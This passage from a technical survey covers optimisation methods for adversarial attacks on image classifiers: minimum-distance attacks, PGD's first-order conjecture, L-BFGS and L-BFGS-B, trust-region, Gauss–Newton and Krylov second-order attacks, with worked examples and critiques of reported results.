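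The second update moves the perturbation against the gradient of the margin and projects it onto the current budget. FMN divides the gradient by its $\ell_2$ norm even when the budget is in $\ell_\infty$, which keeps the gradient's direction, instead of taking its sign. Pintor and colleagues report smaller perturbations and faster convergence than earlier minimum-distance attacks in $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, and comparable results in $\ell_2$. A long search in $\ell_\infty$ evidently does not need the sign step, even though it is the steepest step for a single move. *HO-FMN* (2024) later tuned the attack's settings automatically and started with an infinite budget, which leaves the early steps unrestricted.

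*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the source of AutoAttack's minimum-distance component, adds a rule for restarts. Each restart begins at a random point half as far from the original input as the best adversarial example found so far, which keeps the search where a better one could be. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

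Gradient methods can't minimise the $\ell_0$ norm directly, because it counts changed entries and so has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner worked around this by running their $\ell_2$ attack repeatedly and freezing the pixels that mattered least after each run. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with a smooth approximation and minimises that by gradient descent. One such approximation sums $\delta_i^2/(\delta_i^2 + \sigma)$ over the entries. With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 of an entry and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. *σ-zero* lowers the loss until the label changes, then reduces the approximate count, and goes back to lowering the loss if the label changes back.

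### Does PGD stand for all gradient attacks?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack, and an evaluator doesn't need to run any others. They compared defending against first-order attacks to cryptography, which protects messages against opponents with limited computing power instead of against all conceivable ones.

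Their evidence came from running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images and recording the loss at which every run levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The runs reached different maxima, with end points about as far apart as random points in the budget and the directions to them nearly at right angles. These results suggest that the loss landscape has a great many separate peaks of almost the same height, so it hardly matters which one a search reaches.

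Mądry and colleagues conceded that a few isolated, much higher peaks could exist, but argued that first-order methods would struggle to find them. However, all 100,000 runs used the same update and the same cross-entropy loss, so their agreement shows that PGD gives consistent results but not what a different gradient attack would find. A higher cross-entropy also does not necessarily mean a wrong label.

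Their own networks have held up well. AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 network and from 89.62% to 88.50% on the MNIST network. A loss of only one to three points after several years of stronger attacks supports the conjecture for the models that inspired it.

Resistance to one gradient attack can be almost no guide to resistance to another, even when both attacks use only first derivatives and the same step rule. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 defence that kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% under APGD with a loss built from differences between logits. Another defence kept 69.62% under the first and 29.73% under the second. Pintor and colleagues also warn that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together.

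On the MNIST network, the strongest single attack in AutoAttack was the random search without gradients, which left 88.56% of images correctly classified. Both versions of APGD left 90.57%, a weaker result than Mądry and colleagues had already achieved with 20 restarts of plain PGD.

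## Quasi-Newton methods: L-BFGS and the first attacks on deep networks

Gradient methods base each step only on slopes, so they waste steps when the objective curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Quasi-Newton methods are designed to avoid this by estimating the curvature from gradients already computed. The first attack on deep image networks used a quasi-Newton method called L-BFGS. Textbooks state these methods for minimisation, so an attack meant to raise a loss minimises its negative.

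### What curvature is worth

The function $f(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + 100b^2)$ has its minimum at the origin. Its curvature is 1 along $a$ and 100 along $b$, so its condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is 100.

The gradient is $(a, 100b)$, so a gradient step of size $\alpha$ multiplies $a$ by $1-\alpha$ and $b$ by $1-100\alpha$. If $\alpha$ exceeds 0.02, $|b|$ grows at every step, and at 0.02 each step shrinks $a$ by only 2%. The best fixed size is $2/101$, which multiplies $a$ by $99/101$ and $b$ by $-99/101$. With this step size, reducing the error by a factor of 1000 takes 346 steps.

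Newton's method divides each slope by the curvature in its direction. It moves $a$ by $-a/1$ and $b$ by $-100b/100$, which reaches the minimum in one step from any starting point. When the directions of high and low curvature don't line up with the coordinate axes, the step is $-H^{-1}g$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $g$ is the gradient.

An attack with a fixed budget rarely needs to minimise its loss precisely, because it can stop as soon as the label is wrong. Precision matters more in a search for the smallest perturbation. If the search minimises the loss plus $c$ times the squared $\ell_2$ distance, the distance term adds curvature $2c$ in every direction. When the curvatures of the loss range from 0 to 10, the condition number is 2 for $c = 5$ and 101 for $c = 0.05$. The problem therefore gets harder for gradient descent as $c$ decreases.

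### BFGS: learning the curvature from gradients

BFGS keeps an estimate $M$ of the inverse Hessian and steps along $-Mg$. After a step $s$ that changes the gradient by $q$, it requires the new estimate to satisfy the secant condition, $Mq = s$. For a CIFAR-10 image this gives 3,072 equations for a symmetric matrix with 4.7 million unknown entries. BFGS settles the rest by staying as close as possible, in a suitably weighted norm, to the previous estimate:

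$$M_{\text{new}} = (I - \rho\, s q^{\top})\, M\, (I - \rho\, q s^{\top}) + \rho\, s s^{\top}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{q^{\top}s}$$

In the example, suppose $M$ starts as the identity matrix and the search moves from $(1, 0.6)$ to $(1, 0.5)$. Then $s = (0, -0.1)$, $q = (0, -10)$ and $\rho = 1$. The update gives a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01, which is exactly the inverse Hessian, so the next step reaches the minimum. One update is enough here because the initial guess for $a$ happened to be right. Usually the search needs many steps in different directions to estimate the curvature.

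The update only works if $q^{\top}s > 0$, meaning the slope along the step has increased. If this curvature condition fails, the new $M$ can send the next step uphill.

A line search can enforce the condition. It tries several step lengths $\alpha$ along the direction $p = -Mg$ and accepts one that passes the two Wolfe tests:

$$f(x+\alpha p) \le f(x) + \beta'\alpha\, g^{\top}p, \qquad \nabla f(x+\alpha p)^{\top}p \ge \beta\, g^{\top}p$$

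with $0 < \beta' < \beta < 1$. The left-hand test rejects steps that lower the objective too little for their length. The right-hand test rejects steps that are too short: with $\beta = 0.9$, the downward slope along $p$ must lose at least a tenth of its steepness. That makes the slope at the end greater than the slope at the start, which is the curvature condition.

### L-BFGS: a short memory instead of a matrix

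Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, put the Hessian of a 256 by 256 colour image at 144 gigabytes, and the matrix $M$ is just as large. Liu and Nocedal, in *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization* (1989), avoid storing it. Their L-BFGS keeps the last $m$ pairs of $s$ and $q$, discards the oldest pair when a new one arrives, and computes $Mg$ directly from the pairs with two loops:

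1. Set $v$ to the current gradient.
2. From the newest pair to the oldest, compute $\alpha_i = \rho_i\, s_i^{\top}v$ and subtract $\alpha_i q_i$ from $v$.
3. Multiply $v$ by $\gamma = s^{\top}q / q^{\top}q$, taken from the newest pair.
4. From the oldest pair to the newest, add $(\alpha_i - \rho_i\, q_i^{\top}v)\,s_i$ to $v$.
5. Search along $-v$, trying the full step first.

L-BFGS uses the scale $\gamma$ in directions the stored pairs do not cover. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on a statistics package that runs L-BFGS on graphics processors, interprets $\gamma$ as an estimate of the average inverse curvature.

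At $(1, 0.5)$, the gradient is $(1, 50)$. Using the single pair from the example, step 2 gives $\alpha = -5$ and reduces $v$ to $(1, 0)$. Step 3 multiplies $v$ by $\gamma = 0.01$, and step 4 restores the second entry, for a final $v$ of $(0.01, 0.5)$. The resulting move takes $b$ exactly to zero but changes $a$ by only 0.01, when it needs to change by 1, because L-BFGS treats the function as equally curved along $a$ and $b$. At the next step, the Wolfe test for short steps compensates by requiring a much longer move along $a$.

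Liu and Nocedal found that the scaling helped a great deal on most of their test problems. Storing more pairs also usually reduced the number of function evaluations, though very long histories did not bring dramatic gains. They proved convergence for uniformly convex functions, but the loss of a deep network is not uniformly convex.

With ten pairs, L-BFGS stores 20 vectors of 196,608 numbers for a 256 by 256 colour image, which takes 15 megabytes at four bytes per number. For a CIFAR-10 image it needs about a quarter of a megabyte, while the full matrix needs 36 megabytes, so memory alone doesn't rule out BFGS on small images. The two loops take about $4md$ multiplications, or 8 million for the larger image. One pass through a typical ImageNet network takes billions, so evaluating the network accounts for nearly all the running time.

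### Keeping the pixels in range

Neither method knows that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, and clipping a step that uses curvature can make matters worse. Take the function

$$f(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 + 0.9\,(a+1)(b-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$$

whose minimum, at $(-1, 1)$, lies outside the box. The best point inside the box is $(0, 0.1)$, where $f = 0.095$. A Newton step from there goes to $(-1, 1)$, and clipping brings it back to $(0, 1)$, where $f = 0.5$. The search started at the best allowed point and left it for one that is five times worse.

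Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization* (1995), built the limits into the step itself. Each iteration of their method, L-BFGS-B, works as follows:

1. Use the stored pairs to build a quadratic model of the objective around the current point.
2. Follow the downhill gradient direction, stopping each entry when it reaches its limit, until the model stops falling. The result is the generalised Cauchy point.
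3. Freeze the entries that are at a limit there, and minimise the model over the others, cutting the move short if another entry would leave the box.
4. Search along the line from the current point to the result, and store the new pair.

In the example, step 2 freezes $a$ at 0 because following its slope would take it outside the box. The slope in $b$ is zero, so the search correctly does not move. The computation per iteration still grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. Handling the limits this way matters particularly on MNIST, where nearly every pixel starts at or close to a limit.

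The line search in step 4 only shortens steps, so it can't guarantee the curvature condition. Byrd and colleagues discard any pair that fails it and keep the older pairs.

### How Szegedy and colleagues used it

Szegedy and colleagues gave L-BFGS-B the weighted form, with a perturbation $r$, a target label $l$ and the weight $c$ on the distance:

$$\min_r\; c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^d$$

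They solved it repeatedly, changing $c$ in an outer search. Here a low loss means the network is confident in the wrong label $l$.

The outer search should look for the largest $c$ that still produces the label $l$, although the paper describes it as looking for the minimum. Because $c$ multiplies the distance, lowering it reduces the penalty on distance, so the network gives the label $l$ more readily but the perturbation grows. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a coarse search that raises $c$ until the attack succeeds, followed by a binary search over the last interval. That order suits a $c$ that multiplies the loss. With the objective above, an implementation should start with a large $c$ and lower it.

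Descriptions of the attack also differ on the distance term. Carlini and Wagner square it in their account of the attack, as does the version in *Foolbox* (2017), a library of attacks. Squaring makes the term smooth at $r = 0$, where the search starts and the plain norm is not differentiable.

A small example illustrates why Szegedy and colleagues expected an exact answer only for convex losses. Suppose that a network offers three candidate perturbations:

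| Distance | Loss | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 1.8 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 2.0 | 0.01 | 99% |

The right answer is 1.8, the shortest distance at which the classifier outputs the target class. But the perturbation of length 1.8 gives a lower objective than no perturbation only if $c$ is below 1.33, and a lower objective than the one of length 2.0 only if $c$ is above 2.95. No value of $c$ meets both conditions, so the outer search returns 2.0. With a convex loss, the lowest loss achievable at each distance is a convex curve, so each point on it minimises the objective for some $c$. With a non-convex loss, L-BFGS-B may also stop at a local minimum for any given $c$.

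Even for convex losses, the claim of exactness holds only when there are two classes, because with three or more the decision boundary does not correspond to a single cross-entropy value.

### What they found

On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They found the average distortion that reduced each classifier's accuracy on its training images to 0%, and compared it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 0.3.

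| Classifier | Test error, clean images | Distortion for 0% accuracy | Error, noise of 0.1 | Error, noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
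| Classifier on autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so multiplying these distortions by $\sqrt{784} = 28$ gives $\ell_2$ norms of about 1.6 to 3.9. Noise about five times as large as the adversarial distortion made the two networks with hidden layers misclassify at most one image in 20. Even with noise of standard deviation 1, which leaves the digits hardly readable, accuracy was 51% in one test. The linear classifier with strong weight decay required the largest distortion, but it misclassified a fifth of the clean images.

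The three linear classifiers have convex losses, so L-BFGS-B should come close to their true minimum distances. For the other classifiers, the distances it finds are upper bounds on the minimum.

The attack made AlexNet, the leading ImageNet network of the time, label every example shown as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065. If that figure uses the same measure as the MNIST results, it is about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value. Szegedy and colleagues report that they always found an adversarial example, for every image and every network they studied.

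Because the search minimises the perturbation, it ends just past the decision boundary of the attacked network, which limits transfer to other networks. Adversarial examples for one small MNIST network fooled a second network with different layer sizes 26.2% of the time, and a third network, trained on different images, 5.9% of the time. Scaling up the same perturbations from an average size of 0.062 to 0.1 raised these rates to 98% and 43%, while noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%.

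### What goes wrong on networks

L-BFGS assumes a smooth objective, but most image networks are not smooth functions. They usually use ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the logits are piecewise linear. Within one piece, the gradient of the margin is constant. Unless the distance term adds curvature, a step $s$ within that piece therefore gives a gradient change of $q = 0$, and $\rho = 1/(q^{\top}s)$ is undefined.

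The estimated curvature depends on the length of the step when the step crosses a kink. The function $|x|$ has slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. A step from −1 to 1 changes the slope by 2 over a distance of 2, which gives an estimated curvature of 1. A step from −0.01 to 0.01 gives 100. The true curvature on either side is zero. This problem does not arise in the MNIST networks from the 2013 experiments, which had smooth sigmoid units, but it can arise in AlexNet, which used ReLUs.

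Where the objective curves downwards, the curvature condition can fail even without kinks. *Degree-of-freedom and optimization-dynamic effects on the observability of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky systems* (2025), a study of a chaotic differential equation, describes the common remedy of resetting $M$ to the identity and taking a plain gradient step. Frequent resets leave the search with little curvature information, and the study notes that BFGS can perform poorly where negative curvature is prevalent.

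The line search can often satisfy the condition by trying longer steps, but each trial requires another pass through the network to compute both the objective value and the gradient, since the Wolfe tests use both. PGD computes one gradient per step. The outer search over $c$ also repeats the optimisation for each value of $c$. With ten values of $c$, 50 iterations for each and an average of 1.2 trials per iteration, the attack uses 600 gradients for one image and one target class, compared with 20 for a 20-step run of PGD.

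If any wrong label will do, the attacker also has to pick a target class or repeat the search for each one. *Foolbox* targets the class that a simple gradient attack reaches. The library also offers SLSQP, a quasi-Newton solver that accepts nonlinear constraints, so the attacker can make the loss a constraint and no longer has to search over $c$. But standard implementations of SLSQP store a dense matrix, so memory is again a problem on large images.

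### Attacking many images at once

Graphics processors are efficient only when they process many images together. PGD handles a batch easily because each pixel's update depends only on its own slope. L-BFGS combines all the variables through products such as $q^{\top}s$, so treating a batch as one long input mixes unrelated images. If $q^{\top}s$ is 5 for one image and −1 for another, the total of 4 satisfies the curvature condition, and the second image's invalid pair enters the estimate.

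*Batch Acquisition Function Evaluations and Decouple Optimizer Updates for Faster Bayesian Optimization* (2025) used standard test functions to measure the effect of stacking independent problems into one L-BFGS-B run. Stacking produced nonzero entries in the inverse Hessian estimate where there should have been zeros. In 40 dimensions, the stacked run needed about 3.3 to 29 times as many iterations as runs with separate optimisers. Full BFGS had the same problem, so the limited memory of L-BFGS-B was not the cause.

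The solution is to evaluate the network on the whole batch but keep a separate history and line search for each image. For 100 images of 256 by 256 pixels, with ten vector pairs per image, the histories take 1.5 gigabytes. When some line searches finish early, the program must either hold those images until the rest finish or start their next step while the other searches are still running, which complicates the code.

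### Full BFGS on a few pixels

Zhang and colleagues made full BFGS practical with LP-BFGS, an attack that changes only $K$ entries of the image. With $K = 1{,}000$, the matrix has a million entries and fits in 4 megabytes. LP-BFGS chooses the entries before the search starts with integrated gradients, which estimate how much each input entry contributed to a network's output. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies each entry's average by the entry's change between the two images to get its score. LP-BFGS runs BFGS on the $K$ entries with the highest scores and uses the same hyperbolic tangent as Carlini and Wagner to keep pixel values valid.

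The experiments used 1,000 random test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses Adam, on the same entries for the same 200 iterations and with the same weight on the loss. The table gives the share of images for which each attack succeeded:

| Network and entries changed | BFGS, cross-entropy | BFGS, margin loss | Adam, margin loss |
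|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, 20 | 56.0% | 59.6% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, 100 | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| ImageNet ResNet-34, 100 | 52.2% | 44.6% | 47.9% |
| ImageNet ResNet-34, 1,000 | 97.6% | 83.9% | 96.2% |

The paper reports a prominent advantage for LP-BFGS on ImageNet, but it compares BFGS using cross-entropy with Adam using the margin loss. When both use the margin loss, BFGS is ahead on CIFAR-10 with 20 entries and well behind on ImageNet with 1,000. The cross-entropy version also makes far larger changes. On ImageNet with 1,000 entries, its average $\ell_2$ perturbation was 12.75, compared with 2.69 for BFGS with the margin loss and 1.86 for Adam.

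The choice of entries mattered more than the choice of optimiser when few entries could change. On the ImageNet ResNet-34, BFGS with cross-entropy succeeded on 24.5% of images when it could change the 40 highest-scoring entries and on 9.1% when it could change 40 random ones.

BFGS was also slower. With 1,000 entries, the paper gives average times of 5.55 milliseconds for BFGS with cross-entropy and 1.34 milliseconds for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a ratio of about four. The unit is probably a misprint for seconds, because 200 forward and backward passes through a ResNet-34 cannot finish in a millisecond or two.

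### What replaced L-BFGS

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes the L-BFGS attack as having a high success rate but requiring a lot of computation. Researchers gave up the attack mainly because of this computation, which was also why FGSM replaced it in adversarial training.

For measuring the distance to the boundary, DeepFool was both faster and slightly more accurate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed the two attacks on a laptop:

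| Network | L-BFGS attack | DeepFool | Relative perturbation, L-BFGS attack | Relative perturbation, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | over 2 s | 0.05 s | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, LeNet | over 4 s | 0.11 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | over 7 s | 0.22 s | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | over 50 s | 1.1 s | 0.024 | 0.023 |

The relative perturbation is the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image. At 50 seconds per image, L-BFGS would take nearly six days to process the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, compared with about three hours for DeepFool. The paper gives no L-BFGS figures for ImageNet.

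For careful minimum-distance searches, the Carlini–Wagner attack kept the weighted form but changed the solver and the loss. It also wrote each pixel as a hyperbolic tangent, which removed the advantage L-BFGS-B had from handling the box constraint itself. Carlini and Wagner did not compare L-BFGS with Adam, but they tested cross-entropy, the loss usually paired with L-BFGS. With the hyperbolic tangent and Adam, the average MNIST perturbation was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss, so some of their improvement over the older attack came from the loss.

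None of these papers compared L-BFGS with a gradient method on the same objective using the same number of gradient evaluations. They show that the 2013 attack as a whole, including its outer search and cross-entropy loss, was slow, but not how much L-BFGS contributed to that. The limited-pixel experiments come closer to a fair test, and there the curvature estimate helped mainly when the attack could change only a few dozen entries.

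## Second-order methods: Newton, Krylov and trust-region steps

Second-order methods compute curvature from the network at the current input instead of estimating it from past gradients. This should help a search find the input with the highest loss within the budget. But Newton's method, the best-known way of using a Hessian, can lower the loss when the attacker wants to raise it, and the most commonly attacked networks have little curvature to exploit.

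### When Newton's step goes the wrong way

Newton's step, $\delta = -H^{-1}g$, can lead to a minimum of the loss instead of a maximum. Suppose the perturbation has a single entry, the loss is $L(\delta) = \delta + \delta^2$ and the budget is $|\delta| \le 1$. At $\delta = 0$ the slope is 1 and the curvature is 2, so the Newton step is −0.5, which takes the loss to its minimum of −0.25. The worst case for the classifier is $\delta = 1$, where the loss is 2, and a plain gradient ascent step moves towards it.

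Applying Newton's method to $-L$ doesn't help, because the gradient and the Hessian both change sign and the step stays the same. The true Hessian isn't guaranteed to be positive definite. BFGS avoids this problem because its curvature condition keeps the estimate $M$ positive definite, so $-Mg$ always points downhill on the function it minimises.

When the perturbation $\delta$ has many entries, a Newton step can raise the loss in some directions and lower it in others. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular directions along which the quadratic model curves independently. Along an eigenvector with slope $g_i$ and curvature $h_i$, the Newton step moves by $-g_i/h_i$, which is uphill if the curvature is negative and downhill if it is positive. Dropping the minus sign reverses both. For the loss $\delta + \delta^2$, starting at $\delta = 0$, the reversed step is +0.5, which raises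 the loss to 0.75. For $\delta - \delta^2$, the Newton step of +0.5 reaches the maximum, but the reversed step of −0.5 lowers the loss to −0.75.

### The best step inside a ball

An attack needs the highest point of the quadratic within some radius $r$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le r$$

Where the maximum lies on the surface of the ball, the slope of the quadratic must point straight outwards, or the search could gain by sliding along the surface. That gives $g + H\delta = \lambda\delta$ for some multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, and so

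$$\delta = (\lambda I - H)^{-1}g$$

Several values of $\lambda$ may give a step of length $r$, and the right one is at least as large as the largest curvature in $H$. In the one-entry example, the equation is $(\lambda - 2)\,\delta = 1$. Setting $\lambda = 3$ gives $\delta = 1$ and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives $\delta = -1$, both on the surface of the ball. The right value is $\lambda = 3$, because only it exceeds the curvature of 2. If the quadratic curves downwards in every direction and peaks inside the ball, then $\lambda = 0$ and the formula reduces to Newton's step.

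This step moves by $g_i/(\lambda - h_i)$ along each eigenvector. When the radius is small, $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvatures, so the step nearly follows the gradient. As the radius grows, the step tilts towards the direction of greatest upward curvature. The table compares four steps of length 1 for a loss with slopes (4, 6) and curvatures (6, 1). The best step has $\lambda = 11$.

| Step | Perturbation | Change in loss |
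|---|---|---|
| Best step in the ball | (0.80, 0.60) | 8.90 |
| Gradient | (0.55, 0.83) | 8.48 |
| $H^{-1}g$, shortened | (0.11, 0.99) | 6.94 |
| Newton, $-H^{-1}g$, shortened | (−0.11, −0.99) | −5.87 |

The gradient step achieves 95% of the possible gain without a Hessian. The step along $H^{-1}g$ does worse because dividing by the curvature shortens the move in the first direction, where the loss curves upwards.

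This solution is for an $\ell_2$ ball. An $\ell_\infty$ budget is a box, and maximising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard in general. Second-order attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget therefore compute a step some other way and clip it to the box, so the step is not guaranteed to maximise the quadratic.

The quadratic is only an approximation, so a trust-region method adjusts $r$ according to how accurate it is. After each step, the method divides the actual gain in loss by the gain that the quadratic predicted. If the quadratic predicted 0.50 and the loss rose by 0.45, the ratio is 0.9 and the next radius can be larger. If the loss rose by only 0.05, the method shrinks the radius, usually after going back to the previous point. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao et al., 2018) bases its attacks on this principle. The radius rule is also useful without a Hessian,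 because applying it to a linear approximation gives a gradient method with an adaptive step length, which serves the same purpose as the checkpoints in Auto-PGD.

### How much curvature a ReLU network has

Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the logits are $z(x+\delta) = z(x) + J\delta$, where each row of the Jacobian $J$ is the gradient of one class's logit. The margin is a difference between two logits, so it is also linear within the piece. Its Hessian is therefore zero everywhere except at the kinks between pieces, where it does not exist. A second-order attack on the margin of a ReLU network gains no information from the Hessian beyond what the gradient provides.

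The cross-entropy loss does have curvature, because the softmax is not linear. Written in terms of the logits, the loss is $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, where $p$ is the list of class probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again gives the matrix $S = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$. Since the logits are linear in the input, the chain rule adds only a factor of $J$ on each side:

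$$\nabla L = J^{\top}(p - e_y), \qquad H = J^{\top} S J$$

The curvature along a direction $u$ is the variance of the logits' slopes along $u$, with each class weighted by its probability. For example, the classifier from the first section gives probabilities of about 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for bus. If the cat logit falls by 3 per unit along $u$, the dog logit rises by 2 and the bus logit stays constant, the curvature is the variance of −3, 2 and 0 under those weights, which is about 2.7.

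Three properties of this Hessian follow.

- No curvature is negative, because a variance can't be. Within a piece the cross-entropy has no interior peak, and Newton's step leads to a minimum along every curved direction.
- The rank is at most the number of classes minus one, because the rows of $S$ each add up to zero. A ten-class CIFAR-10 network has curvature in at most nine of 3,072 perpendicular directions.
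- The curvature nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. Multiplying all the logits in the example by ten multiplies the slopes by ten as well, but the curvature drops from 2.7 to about five millionths.

A gradient method can also find these nine directions. The gradient and every column of $H$ are combinations of differences between the classes' logit gradients. With two classes, only one such difference exists, so the gradient already points along the only curved direction and the Hessian can only change the length of the step. With ten classes, an attack such as DeepFool that computes all ten logit gradients already has every direction the Hessian could supply.

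Second-order methods have more curvature to use in other cases. Networks with smooth activations, such as the sigmoid, have curved logits, as do transformers, whose attention layers apply softmaxes inside the network. In a minimum-distance search, the distance term adds its own curvature. A finite step through a ReLU network also crosses many kinks, where the slope changes. An exact Hessian misses these changes, but a quasi-Newton method can capture them by comparing gradients at two separated points.

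### Hessian-vector products

Where curvature does exist, an attack can use it without forming the matrix. For a fixed vector $v$, the number $g^{\top}v$ is the slope of the loss along $v$, and its gradient with respect to the input is $Hv$. Automatic differentiation software computes this exactly, for about the cost of one more gradient. A second way needs only ordinary gradients:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(x + \eta v) - \nabla L(x)}{\eta}$$

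For the function $\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + 100b^2)$ from the previous section, the gradient is (1, 50) at the point (1, 0.5) and (1.01, 51) at (1.01, 0.51). Dividing the difference by $\eta = 0.01$ gives (1, 100), which is the Hessian times the vector (1, 1). On a real network, $\eta$ is hard to choose. If it is too large, the difference includes changes in the gradient that the Hessian at $x$ does not describe, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate.

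A few Hessian-vector products can replace the full Hessian. The Krylov subspace is the set of all linear combinations of $g$, $Hg$, $H^2g$ and so on, up to a chosen number of terms, and each term after $g$ requires one more product. In the two-entry example above, $g$ is (4, 6) and $Hg$ is (24, 6). The best step in the ball, (0.8, 0.6), equals $0.08\,g + 0.02\,Hg$, so one product is enough to find it. In larger problems, a modest number of products often gives a good approximation, because repeated multiplication by $H$ amplifies the components along the directions of strongest curvature.

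Those directions matter most where the gradient is close to zero, since the quadratic term then dominates the change in loss. *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness* (Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early attack aimed at adversarially trained networks, which approximates the second derivative of the loss. The paper reported larger drops in accuracy on these networks than with existing attacks.

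### A Gauss–Newton attack that is mostly a gradient attack

*TEAM* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the full Hessian to expand the true class's logit or probability to second order around the original image. It then minimises this quadratic within a radius $C$ by solving the dual problem, which replaces the constraint with a multiplier. $C$ starts at 0.5 and increases by 0.1 until the label changes. For an $\ell_2$ ball, the dual has the same optimal value as the original quadratic problem even if the Hessian has both positive and negative curvature, so Qian and colleagues did not need to treat the dual solution as only approximately optimal for that reason. The method is approximate because it relies on the quadratic expansion, which it computes once and does not update as $C$ grows.

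The attacked networks had ReLU convolutions followed by one layer of sigmoid units, with 200 units for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10. All the curvature in the logits came from the sigmoid layer. If the networks had used only ReLUs, the Hessian of each logit would have been zero and the quadratic approximation would have been linear.

To avoid computing the Hessian, the paper also gives a Gauss–Newton version. The Gauss–Newton method minimises a squared function $\tfrac{1}{2}f^2$ and replaces its Hessian with a matrix built from first derivatives. When $f$ is a single score, this matrix is $gg^{\top}$, with $g$ the gradient of $f$. It has rank one, so it cannot be inverted until the attack adds a small multiple $\mu$ of the identity. The step then simplifies:

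$$-(gg^{\top} + \mu I)^{-1} g f = -\frac{f}{\|g\|_2^2 + \mu}\; g$$

This step is along the gradient, so the matrix changes only its length. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the step becomes DeepFool's step for a two-class score. The published formulas need two corrections. They set $\mu$ to minus the smallest eigenvalue of $gg^{\top}$, which is zero for any image, so the matrix stays singular. They also take $f$ to be the score of the target class, and minimising its square lowers the target's probability. The paper uses this version only to turn blank black or white images into inputs that the network labels as digits.

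In the reported tests on 300 images per dataset, the full-Hessian attack reached randomly chosen target classes every time, with an average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 1.84 on MNIST and 0.70 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 2.21 on MNIST and 0.75 on CIFAR-10, and failed on 3.8% and 0.8% of attempts respectively. In untargeted tests on MNIST, the full-Hessian attack averaged 0.91, compared with 2.21 for DeepFool.

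However, Qian and colleagues restricted both competing attacks. They fixed the weight $c$ in the Carlini–Wagner attack at 1 instead of searching for the smallest value that works, and they stopped DeepFool after three passes. The $\ell_\infty$ results also suggest a problem, because the average perturbation on MNIST was 2.32, but no pixel can change by more than 1 if its value must stay between 0 and 1. These comparisons can't establish that using the Hessian made the perturbations smaller.

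### The Krylov attack

The most ambitious claims for second-order attacks come from Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, and from an extended journal version by Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training*. Their attack, SOAE, approximates $H^{-1}g$ in a Krylov subspace. Each iteration works as follows:

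1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current image and use it as a first guess for $\delta$.
2. Build the subspace one Hessian-vector product at a time, using differences between gradients.
3. Choose the $\delta$ in the subspace that makes $\|g - H\delta\|_2$ smallest, and stop adding products once this error, relative to its starting value, falls below a threshold $\tau$.
4. Move the image by a fraction of $\delta$ and clip the result to the budget.

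The method in steps 2 and 3 is GMRES, a standard solver for linear equations. In the journal version, Qian and colleagues justify this choice by describing the Hessian as nonsymmetric. But the Hessian of a function with continuous second derivatives is symmetric, and solvers for symmetric matrices need to store only a few vectors instead of the whole subspace.

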